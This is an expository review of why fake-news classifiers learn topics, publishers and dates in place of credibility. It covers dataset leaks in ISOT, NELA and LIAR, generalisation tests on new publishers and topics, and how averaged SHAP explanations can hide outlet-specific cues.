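Suppose that 400 of 1,000 articles are about crime, and that 300 of these are fake and 100 are real. Of the other 600, 200 are fake and 400 are real. "Police" occurs in 80% of the crime articles and 5% of the others, whether they are fake or real.

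| Topic | Articles with "police" | Fake among these | Articles without "police" | Fake among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 320 | 240 (75%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |
| Other | 30 | 10 (33%) | 570 | 190 (33%) |
| All | 350 | 250 (71%) | 650 | 250 (38%) |

Articles that contain "police" are fake 71% of the time, compared with 50% for all articles. Gardner and colleagues' test gives this difference a z of 8.0, and a collector who discarded 60% of the real articles that mention police would produce the same share. But within either topic, articles that contain the word are no more likely to be fake than articles that don't.

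A logistic regression whose only input was the presence of "police" would give the word a weight of ln 4, about 1.39, because the odds that an article is fake are 2.5 with the word and 0.625 without it. A SHAP explanation showing that "police" pushes predictions towards fake would be faithful to that classifier. If the regression also had an input marking crime articles, the weight of "police" would fall to zero and the marker would have a weight of ln 6, about 1.79. Most news classifiers have no such marker, so words like "police", "suspect" and "arrested" act as proxies for the crime topic.

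Now suppose another team takes most of its crime stories from a news agency. Of its 400 crime stories, 100 are fake and 300 are real, while 400 of its 600 other articles are fake. "Police" is as common in each topic as before, but only 100 of the 350 articles that contain it are fake (29%), so the word pushes the prediction towards real.

By contrast, suppose that a credibility cue such as "according to" occurs in 60% of real articles and 30% of fake ones in the original corpus, whatever the topic. Among crime articles, 60% of those with the phrase would be fake, against 84% of those without it. Among articles on other topics, the figures would be 20% and 47%. Articles with the phrase are less likely to be fake in both groups, so the phrase would remain useful if the mix of topics changed.

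### Topic, publisher, style and sourcing

Most words on published lists fall into four groups. Topic words, such as "senator", "surveillance" and "lockdown", can behave like "police" in the example. Publisher traces include agency datelines, copyright notices and image credits. Style words, such as "boasted" or "breaking", reflect how a writer chose to tell the story. Signs of sourcing, such as "said" and "according", suggest where the information came from.

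A publisher's record can be a good reason to believe or doubt an article. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divides indicators of credibility into content signals, which come from the article's text, and context signals, which require outside sources or information about the article. A publisher's reputation is a context signal that an editor can look up. Inferring it from a dateline is riskier, because anybody can type "(Reuters)" and a classifier won't recognize a reliable outlet that was absent from its training data.

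Style and sourcing are better candidates for credibility cues, because both can differ between credible and non-credible articles on the same topic. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian influence campaign with 2,385 from a mainstream press group. They sorted both sets into topics and scored each article's objectivity by weighing names and other factual markers against subjective wording. The propaganda scored lower on average in 19 of the 20 main topics. On average, a propaganda article had quotations in 11% of its sentences, compared with 32% for a mainstream article.

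Other comparisons suggest the same. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), annotators could tell French propaganda from regular press articles even though the two shared topics. *Differences between Health Related News Articles from Reliable and Unreliable Media* (2018) covers one broad topic, health, and reports an average of three quotations per article in reliable outlets and one in unreliable ones. The difference in hyperlinks was smaller, with averages of 8.4 and 6.8 per article.

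None of these comparisons controls for the publisher. Icard and colleagues compared one campaign with one press group, so some of the difference may be house style. They also found that one propaganda article still contained a checklist from the language model that wrote it, including an instruction not to mention other media, which probably explains part of the difference. The operators had apparently asked for fewer traceable sources, so this cue is connected to deception much more directly than a topic word could be. But they could remove the cue by changing one line of their instructions.

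A sourcing word also needs to be checked within each topic before it can count as a general cue, because verbs of speaking in Francis's comparison were linked to credibility on some subjects and to a lack of it on others.

### When is "according to" a sign of good sourcing?

"According to" may show that a reporter checked a claim, or only that an agency habitually uses the phrase. Agency credits are similarly ambiguous. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) mentions credits to the Associated Press in CBS News, PBS News, Fox News and Breitbart, and *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) describes both mainstream and alternative outlets reprinting whole agency articles with clear attribution. The credit accurately identifies the source of the text, but in a corpus where only the reliable outlets reprint agency copy, it would also predict the label. One check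 would be to remove the reprinted articles. If "according to" still separated credible from non-credible articles among those the outlets wrote themselves, an agency's habit could not be the whole explanation.

Even real attributions, such as "according to court records" and "according to people online", can offer very different support. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, "according to" resembles "not", because its effect depends on what follows. A list with one averaged value per word can't show this dependence.

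*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) makes this distinction explicit in its annotations of 50 news articles, which mark passages that could exploit readers' mental shortcuts. Citing an expert counted as exploiting trust in authority only if the credential took the place of evidence. The final annotations had such passages in 19 articles, but six leading language models, given ten annotated examples, reported them in 30 on average. Many of the extra passages contained only the surface cue. Of the passages that the models marked and no annotator did, 59% included a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. All six models flagged one sentence that only cited a public health agency as the source of a fact.

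A word list can also miss good sourcing. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) points out that words like "said" mark some attributions while others are deeply implicit, so an article with few sourcing words may still be well sourced. Conversely, sourcing words can lead readers to trust an article that doesn't deserve it. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) cites experiments in which readers found articles with explicit citations more credible, which gives dishonest writers a reason to imitate such citations.

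Loaded words raise a similar problem. Wessel and Horych (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested a bias detector on 50 biased statements and on neutral sentences that quoted those statements. The detector classified 82% of the biased statements correctly, but only 48% of the neutral sentences. "Disastrous" suggests slant when a reporter uses it to describe a policy, but not necessarily when the reporter is quoting a critic.

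### Is topic a legitimate base rate?

A defender of topic words could accept all this and still argue that if crime stories are false more often than stories on other subjects, a crime story deserves more suspicion from the start. A topic can help predict falsehood without causing it, just as moonlight can help predict tides. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion depends on the application.

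The argument is sound as far as it goes, and its example correctly uses the topic to set the base rate and the sourcing to adjust it. The odds that a crime article is fake are 300 to 100, or 3 to 1. "According to" is half as common in fake articles as in real ones, so finding it halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

Topic is also useful for deciding which articles to check. Fact-checkers with time to read 400 of the 1,000 articles would find 300 fakes by reading all the crime stories, but only about 200 by choosing at random.

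For this to work, the rates in the corpus must match the rates in the news the classifier will see. Veitch and colleagues describe how a hidden common cause or a rule for selecting examples can create a link in a corpus that doesn't carry over. Selection is common in news corpora because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and researchers choose which outlets supply the real articles and often aim for equal numbers of fake and real ones. Suppose that in an ordinary news feed 6% of crime stories and 1% of other stories are false. Crime stories still have about six times the odds of being false, as in the example, but 94% of them are true. A classifier that had learned a 75% base rate would greatly overestimate their chance of being false.

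Icard and colleagues' data offer some evidence that falsehood clusters by topic, since the propaganda sites and the mainstream press gave very different amounts of coverage to several subjects. But the researchers picked the mainstream articles for their similarity to the propaganda, so the counts do not show how often stories on each subject are false. The data also cover only one campaign over one year, and another campaign might choose other subjects.

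Even an accurate base rate can't separate a true story about crime from a false one, because it gives both the same probability. A classifier that used only topic would call all 400 crime articles fake and the other 600 real. It would be right about 700 of the 1,000, but it would flag all 100 true crime articles and miss all 200 false articles on other topics. Better sourcing would not change how it labeled a crime article, and someone writing false stories could avoid detection by choosing another topic.

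Judging a particular story requires evidence about its claims, and some of that evidence lies outside the article. For misinformation labels, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) therefore asked annotators to check whether each article agreed with trustworthy reference information provided with it.

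## Do news classifiers learn topics and publishers in place of credibility?

News classifiers largely learn topics and publishers in place of credibility, at least when their real and fake training articles come from different publishers. Classifiers trained on such articles can be almost perfect on familiar publishers but much worse on new ones. The gap is narrower when the training articles come from hundreds of publishers, so classifiers probably also learn something more general, though it may not be credibility.

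Training rewards a classifier only for matching the labels, so it does nothing to prevent the classifier from learning topics and publishers in place of credibility. Verma (2026) points out in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A rule that recognizes Reuters would therefore score as well on ISOT as one that recognizes accurate reporting, and training tends to settle on whichever is easier to extract from the text. Recognizing Reuters is much easier because its house style shows in nearly every sentence, whereas checking a fact usually takes evidence from outside the article.

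### How labels become tied to publishers and topics

When a dataset gives every article its publisher's rating, the label describes the publisher and only indirectly the article. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the failed US Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and very similar to what better-rated outlets such as the BBC published that day. It still counts as unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low score for factual reporting.

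It isn't clear how common such mismatches are. According to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, a team that judged 1,000 articles one by one found that publisher labels matched its own only 51% of the time. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, read 157 articles and found 30 that probably or certainly lacked credibility. Of these, 26 came from publishers rated as questionable or as sources of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, so the ratings carry some information about single articles. But unreliable outlets also print ordinary news, and a classifier can match the publisher's label on those articles only by recognizing the outlet or something correlated with it.

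Labels from fact-checkers avoid this problem but supply many fake articles and few real ones, because fact-checkers concentrate on popular falsehoods that they can check. Verhoeven and colleagues note that researchers commonly fill the gap with articles from a few mainstream publishers, as Shu and colleagues did when they counted everything from E! Online as real. The fake articles in such a corpus then reflect what fact-checkers chose to investigate, while the real ones reflect what a few newsrooms chose to cover.

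In corpora of social media posts, a single event can tie a name to a label. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) describes 80 posts about one event, all labelled true, of which 78 contain the name of the actor Paul Walker. With a random split, a classifier that relies on the name also does well on the test posts. Keywords can also determine the labels themselves. In one of these corpora, the collection software labelled a post false because it contained the words "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo", although the post linked to an authentic Reuters photograph.

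Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 corpora in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. For each corpus they could test, they trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words, excluding stop words. On ISOT, this classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.918. They flagged 6 of the 26 corpora of short claims, and 6 of the 8 corpora of longer texts, as having suspiciously predictive words. On LIAR, where one fact-checking site rated all the statements, the classifier scored 0.395, below the 0.493 from random guessing.

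Some of the predictive words are politicians' names. In TruthSeeker2023, a corpus of tweets, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled false, as are 10,620 of the 10,664 that mention Biden, while 63% of those that mention Trump are labelled true. A classifier trained on these tweets would probably treat "biden" as a sign of falsehood.

Dates can be just as predictive when researchers collect the two classes at different times. Thibault and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.877 on ISOT using only the publication date. Verma counted 2,926 fake articles in ISOT from outside the period that the real ones cover. A classifier that never sees the date can still pick up on the events of each period.

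FakeNewsAMT is one of the two corpora of longer texts that passed the 40-word test, with a score of 0.457. Volunteers wrote its fake articles by editing real ones, so both classes cover the same stories. That largely removes topic as a cue, but Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a classifier could still learn to tell the journalists' style from the volunteers'.

### What happens with new publishers?

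In an early study, Zhou and colleagues measured how much these problems inflate scores. They first trained a logistic regression on the headlines in FakeNewsNet. The words with the highest weights for unreliable news included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while "season", "awards" and "2018" pointed to reliable news. The classifier was about 78% accurate, and a BERT model that was also given the articles reached only 81%. The researchers attribute the pattern to which stories fact-checkers select, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities. The classifier is therefore biased toward labeling a story about Brad Pitt unreliable, even if it is true.

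Their main experiment used NELA-GT-2018, with equal numbers of articles from reliable and unreliable publishers, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a more extensively pre-trained version of BERT, fell from 96.9% on a random split to 80.4% on a source-disjoint one. In a third test, they used the random split again but shuffled the labels among publishers. Each publisher's articles still shared one label, but that label no longer had anything to do with reliability.

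| Classifier and input | Random split | New publishers | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headlines | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, headlines | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, headlines and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

With shuffled labels, a model can score well only by recognizing publishers and memorizing each one's label. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped by less than two points, so the model can memorize publishers, and an accuracy of 96.9% is no evidence that it has learned anything about credibility. This result alone does not show that RoBERTa memorized publishers when it had the true labels, because real credibility cues were then available too. Zhou and colleagues go further and suggest that the models bypass the real task.

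The results for headlines call for some caution about that conclusion. Both classifiers scored about 11 points higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, so the headlines of reliable publishers must have something in common beyond each outlet's habits. That could be careful wording or, equally, a shared interest in certain subjects. With full articles, the scores on true and shuffled labels were both so close to 100% that a similar difference would hardly show.

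The test on new publishers is more direct evidence that RoBERTa used publisher identity when trained on the true labels, since its accuracy fell by about 17 points when it could no longer recognize the publishers. That drop is an average over five ways of dividing the publishers. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across the runs, so a single source-disjoint test can be very misleading in either direction.

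The researchers suspected that RoBERTa did well on new publishers that resembled familiar ones with the same label. They compared the ten publishers it classified best with the ten it classified worst, and the best-classified ones were relatively closer to training publishers with the same label. However, they measured closeness using RoBERTa's internal representation of each article, which training had shaped to separate the two labels. Publishers that the model classifies correctly are likely to be close to training publishers with the same label by that measure, so the result is partly circular.

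Changing the split also changes the test articles, and the new ones may be harder. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), a study of political leaning, avoids this problem by using the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets as the test set in two conditions. In one condition, the researchers exclude 5,470 other articles by those outlets, and in the other they add them to the pool for training and validation. Any difference in the score then comes from having seen the outlets before.

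### Do more publishers help?

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the test on new publishers at a much larger scale, with 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers in the NELA collections. They deleted duplicates and masked passages in which an outlet referred to itself. They then trained DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, keeping most of its weights fixed. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

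| Held out from training | Familiar material | Held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The classifier's score fell by around a fifth on new publishers and by around a fifth on new topics. Both drops were smaller than the researchers had expected. They then limited the training set to the most prolific publisher in each rating category, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The average gap in score between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. ISOT is close to this extreme because all of its real articles come from one publisher.

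A classifier that had never seen an article about COVID-19 did no worse on the subject, presumably because familiar publishers wrote about it in their usual way. This suggests that unfamiliar words are not the main obstacle. When trained on left-leaning and centrist outlets, the classifier did badly on both reliable and unreliable right-leaning ones, so it may have relied partly on political vocabulary as another stand-in for credibility.

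There is also evidence that memorizing publishers doesn't fully explain how these classifiers perform. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same kind of model to name each article's publisher, it scored only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for reliability, and it succeeded mainly with the largest publishers. This seems to contradict the shuffled-label experiment, but their model had most of its weights fixed, which left it less room to memorize than a fully trained RoBERTa. A classifier could also exploit publisher differences by recognizing a few broad groups of outlets, without telling all 488 publishers apart. Even in this setup, each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles nearly doubled the odds of classifying its other articles correctly, so familiarity clearly mattered to some extent.

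In *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, Przybyła used 103,219 documents from 223 sources and found that general-purpose text classifiers overfitted to the sources in the training data. But two classifiers designed to rely on style remained highly accurate on topics they had not seen, so the choice of features can reduce the problem.

Large language models have a different advantage in that they may already have learned about the publishers. On a sample of 28,000 of the NELA articles, Verhoeven and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored 0.46 and 0.52, against 0.41 for the trained classifier. Their written reasoning often mentioned the publishers and people quoted in an article and how reliable they were. A source-disjoint split of the training articles doesn't make a well-known outlet new to such a model.

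### What remains of ISOT after cleaning?

Verma's audit of ISOT, from September 2026, takes one corpus apart in detail. It mostly uses linear classifiers on TF-IDF values.

Each article has a subject tag, and no tag appears in both classes. Real articles are tagged "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other tags, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier given only the tag, without any of the article text, reached an F1 of 1.000. The scores of any study that included the tag as an input therefore don't show whether its classifier learned anything from the text.

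The text itself has two more leaks. The agency credit "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Because the corpus contains thousands of duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles in an ordinary random split also appear word for word in the training set. Removing the credit and the duplicates lowered a logistic regression's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma presents this as the effect of removing all three leaks, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 did not use the subject tag, so the small drop reflects only the other two.

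A score of 0.98 is still far too high for a program that cannot check facts. Deleting the 100 words with the largest weights, along with every two-word phrase that contained them, left an F1 of 0.960, and deleting the top 1,000 in the same way left 0.926. The remaining signal is also very easy to learn, since 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933, and headlines alone gave 0.927.

Among the deleted words, the strongest signs of real news included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", a heading that Reuters puts on background summaries. These are typical of agency reports. The strongest signs of fake news included "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from the way websites present stories and credit pictures. None of these words shows what an article is about, so in this corpus the publisher, rather than the topic, often stands in for credibility.

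"Said" is the only word here that might be a credibility cue, but all the real articles in ISOT come from one news agency, so the dataset can't show whether the word reflects credibility or that agency's style.

These are regression weights, not SHAP values, but a logistic regression's SHAP values are calculated from its weights, so a SHAP list for this classifier would contain much the same words. The deletion test shows why removing the suspicious words on such a list would not make the classifier trustworthy. Hundreds of other words reveal the publisher nearly as well, and most of them would not appear in a chart of the top twenty.

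### From political news to world news

Verma also tested the classifiers on new topics. The training set combined Reuters' political news with fake articles under three of the subject tags, and the test set combined Reuters' world news with fake articles under the other three. The classifiers included DistilBERT and a linear classifier that had done best on validation articles.

| Test | Best linear classifier | DistilBERT |
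|---|---|---|
| Random split, F1 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New topics, F1 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, class proportions matched, F1 | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The second row exaggerates the drop in performance. Fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the new-topic one. A larger share of real articles gives the classifier more chances to flag one by mistake, so precision falls even if it judges each class as well as before. The third row corrects for this by using random subsets of the real articles, small enough to bring the fake share back to 46%. With that correction, the linear classifier's score fell about five points, from 0.991 to 0.943.

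DistilBERT's 0.689 is only slightly better than the 0.63 that a program would score on the matched set by calling every article fake. The same program would score 0.21 on the original set. DistilBERT came close to doing this, flagging 99.9% of the fake articles and, judging by its precision and recall, about 77% of the real ones, compared with roughly 5% for the linear classifier. Four further training runs gave similar results. Validation, the usual safeguard, did not reveal the problem. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same topics as the training set, so a researcher choosing between the two models on that basis would have picked DistilBERT.

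DistilBERT still tended to score fake articles higher than real ones. With the best possible cut-off between fake and real, its F1 on the original new-topic set would have been 0.80. But finding that cut-off requires labelled articles on the new topics, which someone deploying a classifier on future news wouldn't have.

All the real articles in both the training data and this test came from Reuters, yet DistilBERT rejected most of the agency's world news. A model that had learned only Reuters' general style should have accepted these articles, so DistilBERT must have relied partly on subject matter or on wording habits peculiar to the agency's political coverage. The linear classifier seems to have relied more on conventions common to everything Reuters publishes.

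The split can't separate these possibilities because, as Verma acknowledges, the subject tags on fake articles partly reflect which publication an article came from and when it was collected, as well as its topic. The five-point loss is therefore the combined effect of changes in all three. A corpus that names the publisher of every fake article would allow a cleaner test.

Splitting ISOT by date, however, made very little difference. DistilBERT still had an F1 of 0.992 when trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. House styles hardly changed over the period, so a classifier that depends on them can still score well. Researchers sometimes choose a date split as a realistic test because a deployed classifier has to judge future news, but it would not reveal this reliance on house style.

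### Holding out articles on Trump

In *The Language of Fake News*, an earlier paper from MIT (2018), O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues tested whether a classifier could work on a topic missing from its training data. They took fake articles from a collection covering 244 websites and real ones from *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, all from the month around the 2016 US presidential election. They removed headlines, authors, dates, links and phrases such as "Share on Facebook", which left 16,400 articles. They set aside the 4,416 that contained the word "Trump" and trained a convolutional network on the rest.

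The network classified 87.7% of the Trump articles correctly, compared with 93.5% of test articles on familiar topics. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted somewhat to topics but had also learned language patterns, such as exaggeration, that apply to new topics. The overfitting is well supported, but the evidence for general language patterns is weaker because the same publishers appeared in training and testing. The real news came from only two newspapers, so a network that had learned to recognize *The Guardian* would also do well on its articles about Trump.

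The words useful to the network fit that explanation at least as well as they fit exaggeration. The list for real news includes "novelist", "theatrical", "tackle" and "inquest", which suggest the arts, sport and court pages of a British newspaper. It also includes the British spelling "sombre". About four in five of the real articles the researchers collected came from *The Guardian*.

The topic wasn't entirely new to the classifier either, because articles about Hillary Clinton, WikiLeaks or the Republicans stayed in the training set as long as they didn't mention Trump. The researchers note that such subjects were more common in the fake articles. They don't give the share of fake articles in the Trump set, so it's hard to say how much better 87.7% is than a simple guess.

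### Results on other corpora

In tests by Kishi and colleagues, BERT trained on ISOT failed on FakeNewsNet and the Kaggle corpus. These failures could have several causes, because switching to a different corpus changes the topics, publishers and collection methods together. Their automatic sorting of the articles showed that ISOT and the Kaggle corpus are both mainly about politics, while FakeNewsNet is not. Topic may therefore explain part of the failure on FakeNewsNet, but it is a less convincing explanation for the failure on Kaggle.

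The classifier failed almost completely on Kaggle. Its accuracy of 0.548 and macro-F1 of 0.354 are the scores it would get by giving every article the same label if 54.8% of the articles had that label. A classifier trained on Kaggle reached 0.816 on ISOT, well above its 0.631 on Kaggle's own test articles. Real and fake articles in ISOT are apparently so different that even a mediocre classifier can separate them.

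Variety in the training data helped more than precise labels did. BERT trained on NELA-GT-2019, with only publisher ratings as labels, scored 0.671 on Kaggle and 0.600 on FakeNewsNet. Adding the same NELA articles to each of the smaller corpora raised the average macro-F1 on the other corpora by 27 points and lowered it on the original corpus by less than one point. The ISOT-trained classifier's score on Kaggle rose from 0.354 to 0.704.

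The NELA-trained classifier also scored 0.961 on ISOT, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The NELA collections include Reuters, so the classifier may have identified the Reuters articles in ISOT by publisher-specific patterns it learned in training.

A classifier trained on NELA-GT-2019 had a macro-F1 of 0.787 on held-out 2019 articles but only 0.613 on NELA-GT-2020, although both editions follow the same labelling rules. Kishi and colleagues suggest that the passage of time or the change in outlets may explain the drop. The second seems more likely, as the later edition has about twice as many outlets. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on 2018 articles, tested them month by month through 2019, and saw no clear decline. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that performance across years closely followed the number of publishers the years shared.

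In the test furthest from the training data, Verma ran ISOT-trained classifiers on 1,267 statements from LIAR, with the six ratings merged into fake and real. Verma measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Both models in the table had stayed above 0.96 on new topics within ISOT, but on LIAR the ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than labeling every statement real, which would be right 56% of the time.

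This is only limited evidence against the classifiers. LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles, which average 415 words, so the test changes the kind of text as well as the source. Thibault and colleagues also class LIAR among the corpora in which more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search, often because a claim leaves out who said something, or when. Even classifiers trained on LIAR do poorly from the text alone, so those trained on ISOT could not be expected to score well on it. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained nine kinds of classifier on LIAR. The most accurate, a linear classifier that used simple word counts, was right 62.4% of the time on the two-way task, about the same as the 62% an earlier study reported for RoBERTa.

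On the original six ratings, none of the nine classifiers exceeded a weighted F1 (an average across the ratings that counts common ones more) of about 0.32. XGBoost was 99.9% accurate on the training statements and 24.9% on the test statements. Hasan and colleagues interpret such gaps as shortcut learning, meaning reliance on superficial cues. Overfitting is probably a better description, because what XGBoost had memorized did not help even on other statements from the same corpus. A random split reveals overfitting, but it hides a shortcut like the Reuters credit, which also helps on other ISOT articles.

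LIAR is a more informative comparison. A single fact-checking site selected and rated all its statements, so true and false ones do not come from different publishers with different house styles, and accuracy drops from 99% to 62%. The short texts are unlikely to explain this drop, since the headlines in ISOT are also short and were enough for an F1 of 0.927.

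## Can a SHAP list misstate what the classifier uses?

The weights of a logistic regression show how it uses each word, so they can be used to check a SHAP list. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers compared the two rankings, found that they disagreed badly, and concluded that SHAP might not be suitable for text. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that averaging SHAP values over a corpus pushes rare words such as outlet names down the list, even when the values for each article are correct. SHAP can also mislead about a single article, mainly when several words carry the same signal or when the classifier behaves oddly on text with words missing.

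The team trained the regression on articles from NELA-GT-2019, half from reliable outlets and half from unreliable ones, and deliberately kept outlet names and common words such as "the" in the vocabulary. The regression evidently learned to recognize publishers to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 83.8% on a random split to 74.5% on outlets it had not seen. DistilBERT's accuracy fell even more, from 91.3% to 75.4%.

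They then ranked the regression's words and short phrases by the size of their weights and, separately, by their average absolute SHAP values. Only 18 entries were in the top 50 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed between 35% and 40% in longer lists. The SHAP top 50 lacked eight outlet names that were in the top 50 by weight, including "ap" (7th), "natural news" (9th) and "breitbart" (30th). "Tass", a Russian state news agency, ranked 3rd by weight but 30th by SHAP value. Of the 32 entries only in the SHAP top 50, 20 were function words or combinations of them, such as "in", "it" and "that the". "The" was in the SHAP top 50 although it ranked 6,557th by weight.

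### Why averaging pushes outlet names down

Suppose that each input simply records whether a word is present (1) or absent (0), and that the word occurs in a share p of all articles. Its average value is then p, so the SHAP formula for logistic regression gives w(1 − p) where the word is present and −wp where it is absent. Averaging the absolute values over all articles gives

p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2|w|p(1 − p)

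The result depends on how common the word is as well as on its weight, as two invented words show.

| | Weight | Share of articles | SHAP value if present | SHAP value if absent | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 5 | 1% | +4.95 | −0.05 | 0.099 |
| Function word | 0.3 | 60% | +0.12 | −0.18 | 0.144 |

In an article that contains both, the outlet name has about forty times the influence of the function word, yet it ranks lower in the averaged list. Both rankings are correct, because the weight measures a word's effect when it occurs and the average measures how much the word moved scores across the corpus. The outlet name would rank far ahead if the average covered only the articles in which each word occurs, as Ghosh's did.

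The factor p(1 − p) is largest when a word occurs in half of the articles. An outlet name with a weight of 5 would then score 2.5, which is roughly the case for "reuters" in ISOT. The articles in NELA-GT-2019 come from 260 outlets, so each name is rare. Dozens of names could strongly affect the classifier's predictions without any reaching the top of the list. In a corpus like this, the absence of outlet names from a short SHAP list is very weak evidence that the classifier ignores publishers.

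Bašić and colleagues used TF-IDF values, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. For any input, the average absolute SHAP value is the size of the weight times the input's average distance from its mean. This also explains how a word in nearly every article can rank highly. By default, the software they used adds 1 to the logarithm in the TF-IDF formula, so "the" keeps a nonzero value that varies with how often each article uses it. Suppose its average distance from the mean is 0.08. An outlet name with a value of 0.2 in 1% of articles has an average distance of only about 0.004, so "the" could have the same average absolute SHAP value with a twentieth of the weight.

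It isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from averaging, because the paper doesn't give the weights of most words or name the version of SHAP. The version for linear models gives exact values, while others add sampling error. Multiplying each weight by its input's average distance from the mean would show how much of the mismatch remains after accounting for averaging.

The researchers' second reason for doubting SHAP is that the regression's top word for the reliable class in several articles was also its top word for the unreliable class in others. They call this impossible, but the formula predicts it. The function word in the table pushes the score up where it is present and down where it is absent. With TF-IDF values, a word that is present but less frequent than usual can also push the score opposite to its usual direction when present.

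Their DistilBERT examples are harder to explain. In an article about figure skating, SHAP showed "skating" pushing the prediction towards unreliable in the title and towards reliable in the first sentence. The researchers doubted that the model would treat the word so differently in two such similar contexts, although a transformer may treat the same word differently in different places. In another text, 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. Since DistilBERT has no simple weights to compare with the SHAP values, the examples alone can't show whether the problem is in the explanation or the classifier.

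### When several words carry the same signal

Suppose an article contains ten publisher traces, such as a dateline, a copyright notice and an image credit. Any one of them lowers the classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.1, and the others then add nothing. SHAP averages each trace's effect over all the orders in which the traces can be added. The first trace added accounts for the whole change of −0.4, and each trace comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a SHAP value of −0.04.

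If a topic word in the same article adds 0.05 to the output whatever else is present, it will rank above every trace, even though the traces together have eight times its effect. Deleting any one trace would also leave the output unchanged, because nine would remain. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier depends mainly on topic. Adding up the ten values gives the correct total of −0.4, but only a reader who already suspects that the words belong together would add them.

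This can happen even when the SHAP values are calculated correctly. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list symmetry among the conditions that define the Shapley value. Under symmetry, two inputs must get the same value if adding either one to any subset of the other inputs changes the output by the same amount. They also show that duplicating one input changes the values of the others. For example, in the article with only "police" and "reuters", the SHAP values were +0.125 for "police" and −0.475 for "reuters". Suppose the article also contains "washington", and the classifier reacts to "washington", "reuters" or both exactly as it did to "reuters" alone.

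| | "police" | "reuters" | "washington" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | +0.125 | −0.475 | – | −0.35 |
| Three words | +0.100 | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.35 |

The SHAP value of "police" falls by a fifth, although the classifier treats the word as before. It falls because "police" has less effect once a trace is present, and a trace now precedes it in two-thirds of the orders instead of half.

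Training can also divide credit among correlated words. Chen and colleagues compare two penalties that keep a linear model's weights small. The lasso tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero, while the elastic net spreads weight across the group. Two teams could therefore train on the same articles and get quite different lists, one with "reuters" near the top and the other with many weaker traces of the publisher further down. Both lists could be faithful to their classifiers. This is likely to matter a lot in a corpus like ISOT, where hundreds of words identify the publisher.

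### Should correlations between words be kept or broken?

When SHAP fills in the words it leaves out, it can break the correlations between words, which makes its values true to the model, or keep them, which makes its values true to the data. Suppose a classifier uses only the word "reuters" and outputs 0.1 when it is present and 0.8 when it is absent. Half of all articles contain "reuters", so the average output is 0.45. Among articles with "senate", 90% contain "reuters", so the expected output given only "senate" falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The SHAP values for an article with both words are as follows.

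| | "senate" | "reuters" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 0 | −0.35 |
| Correlations kept | −0.14 | −0.21 |

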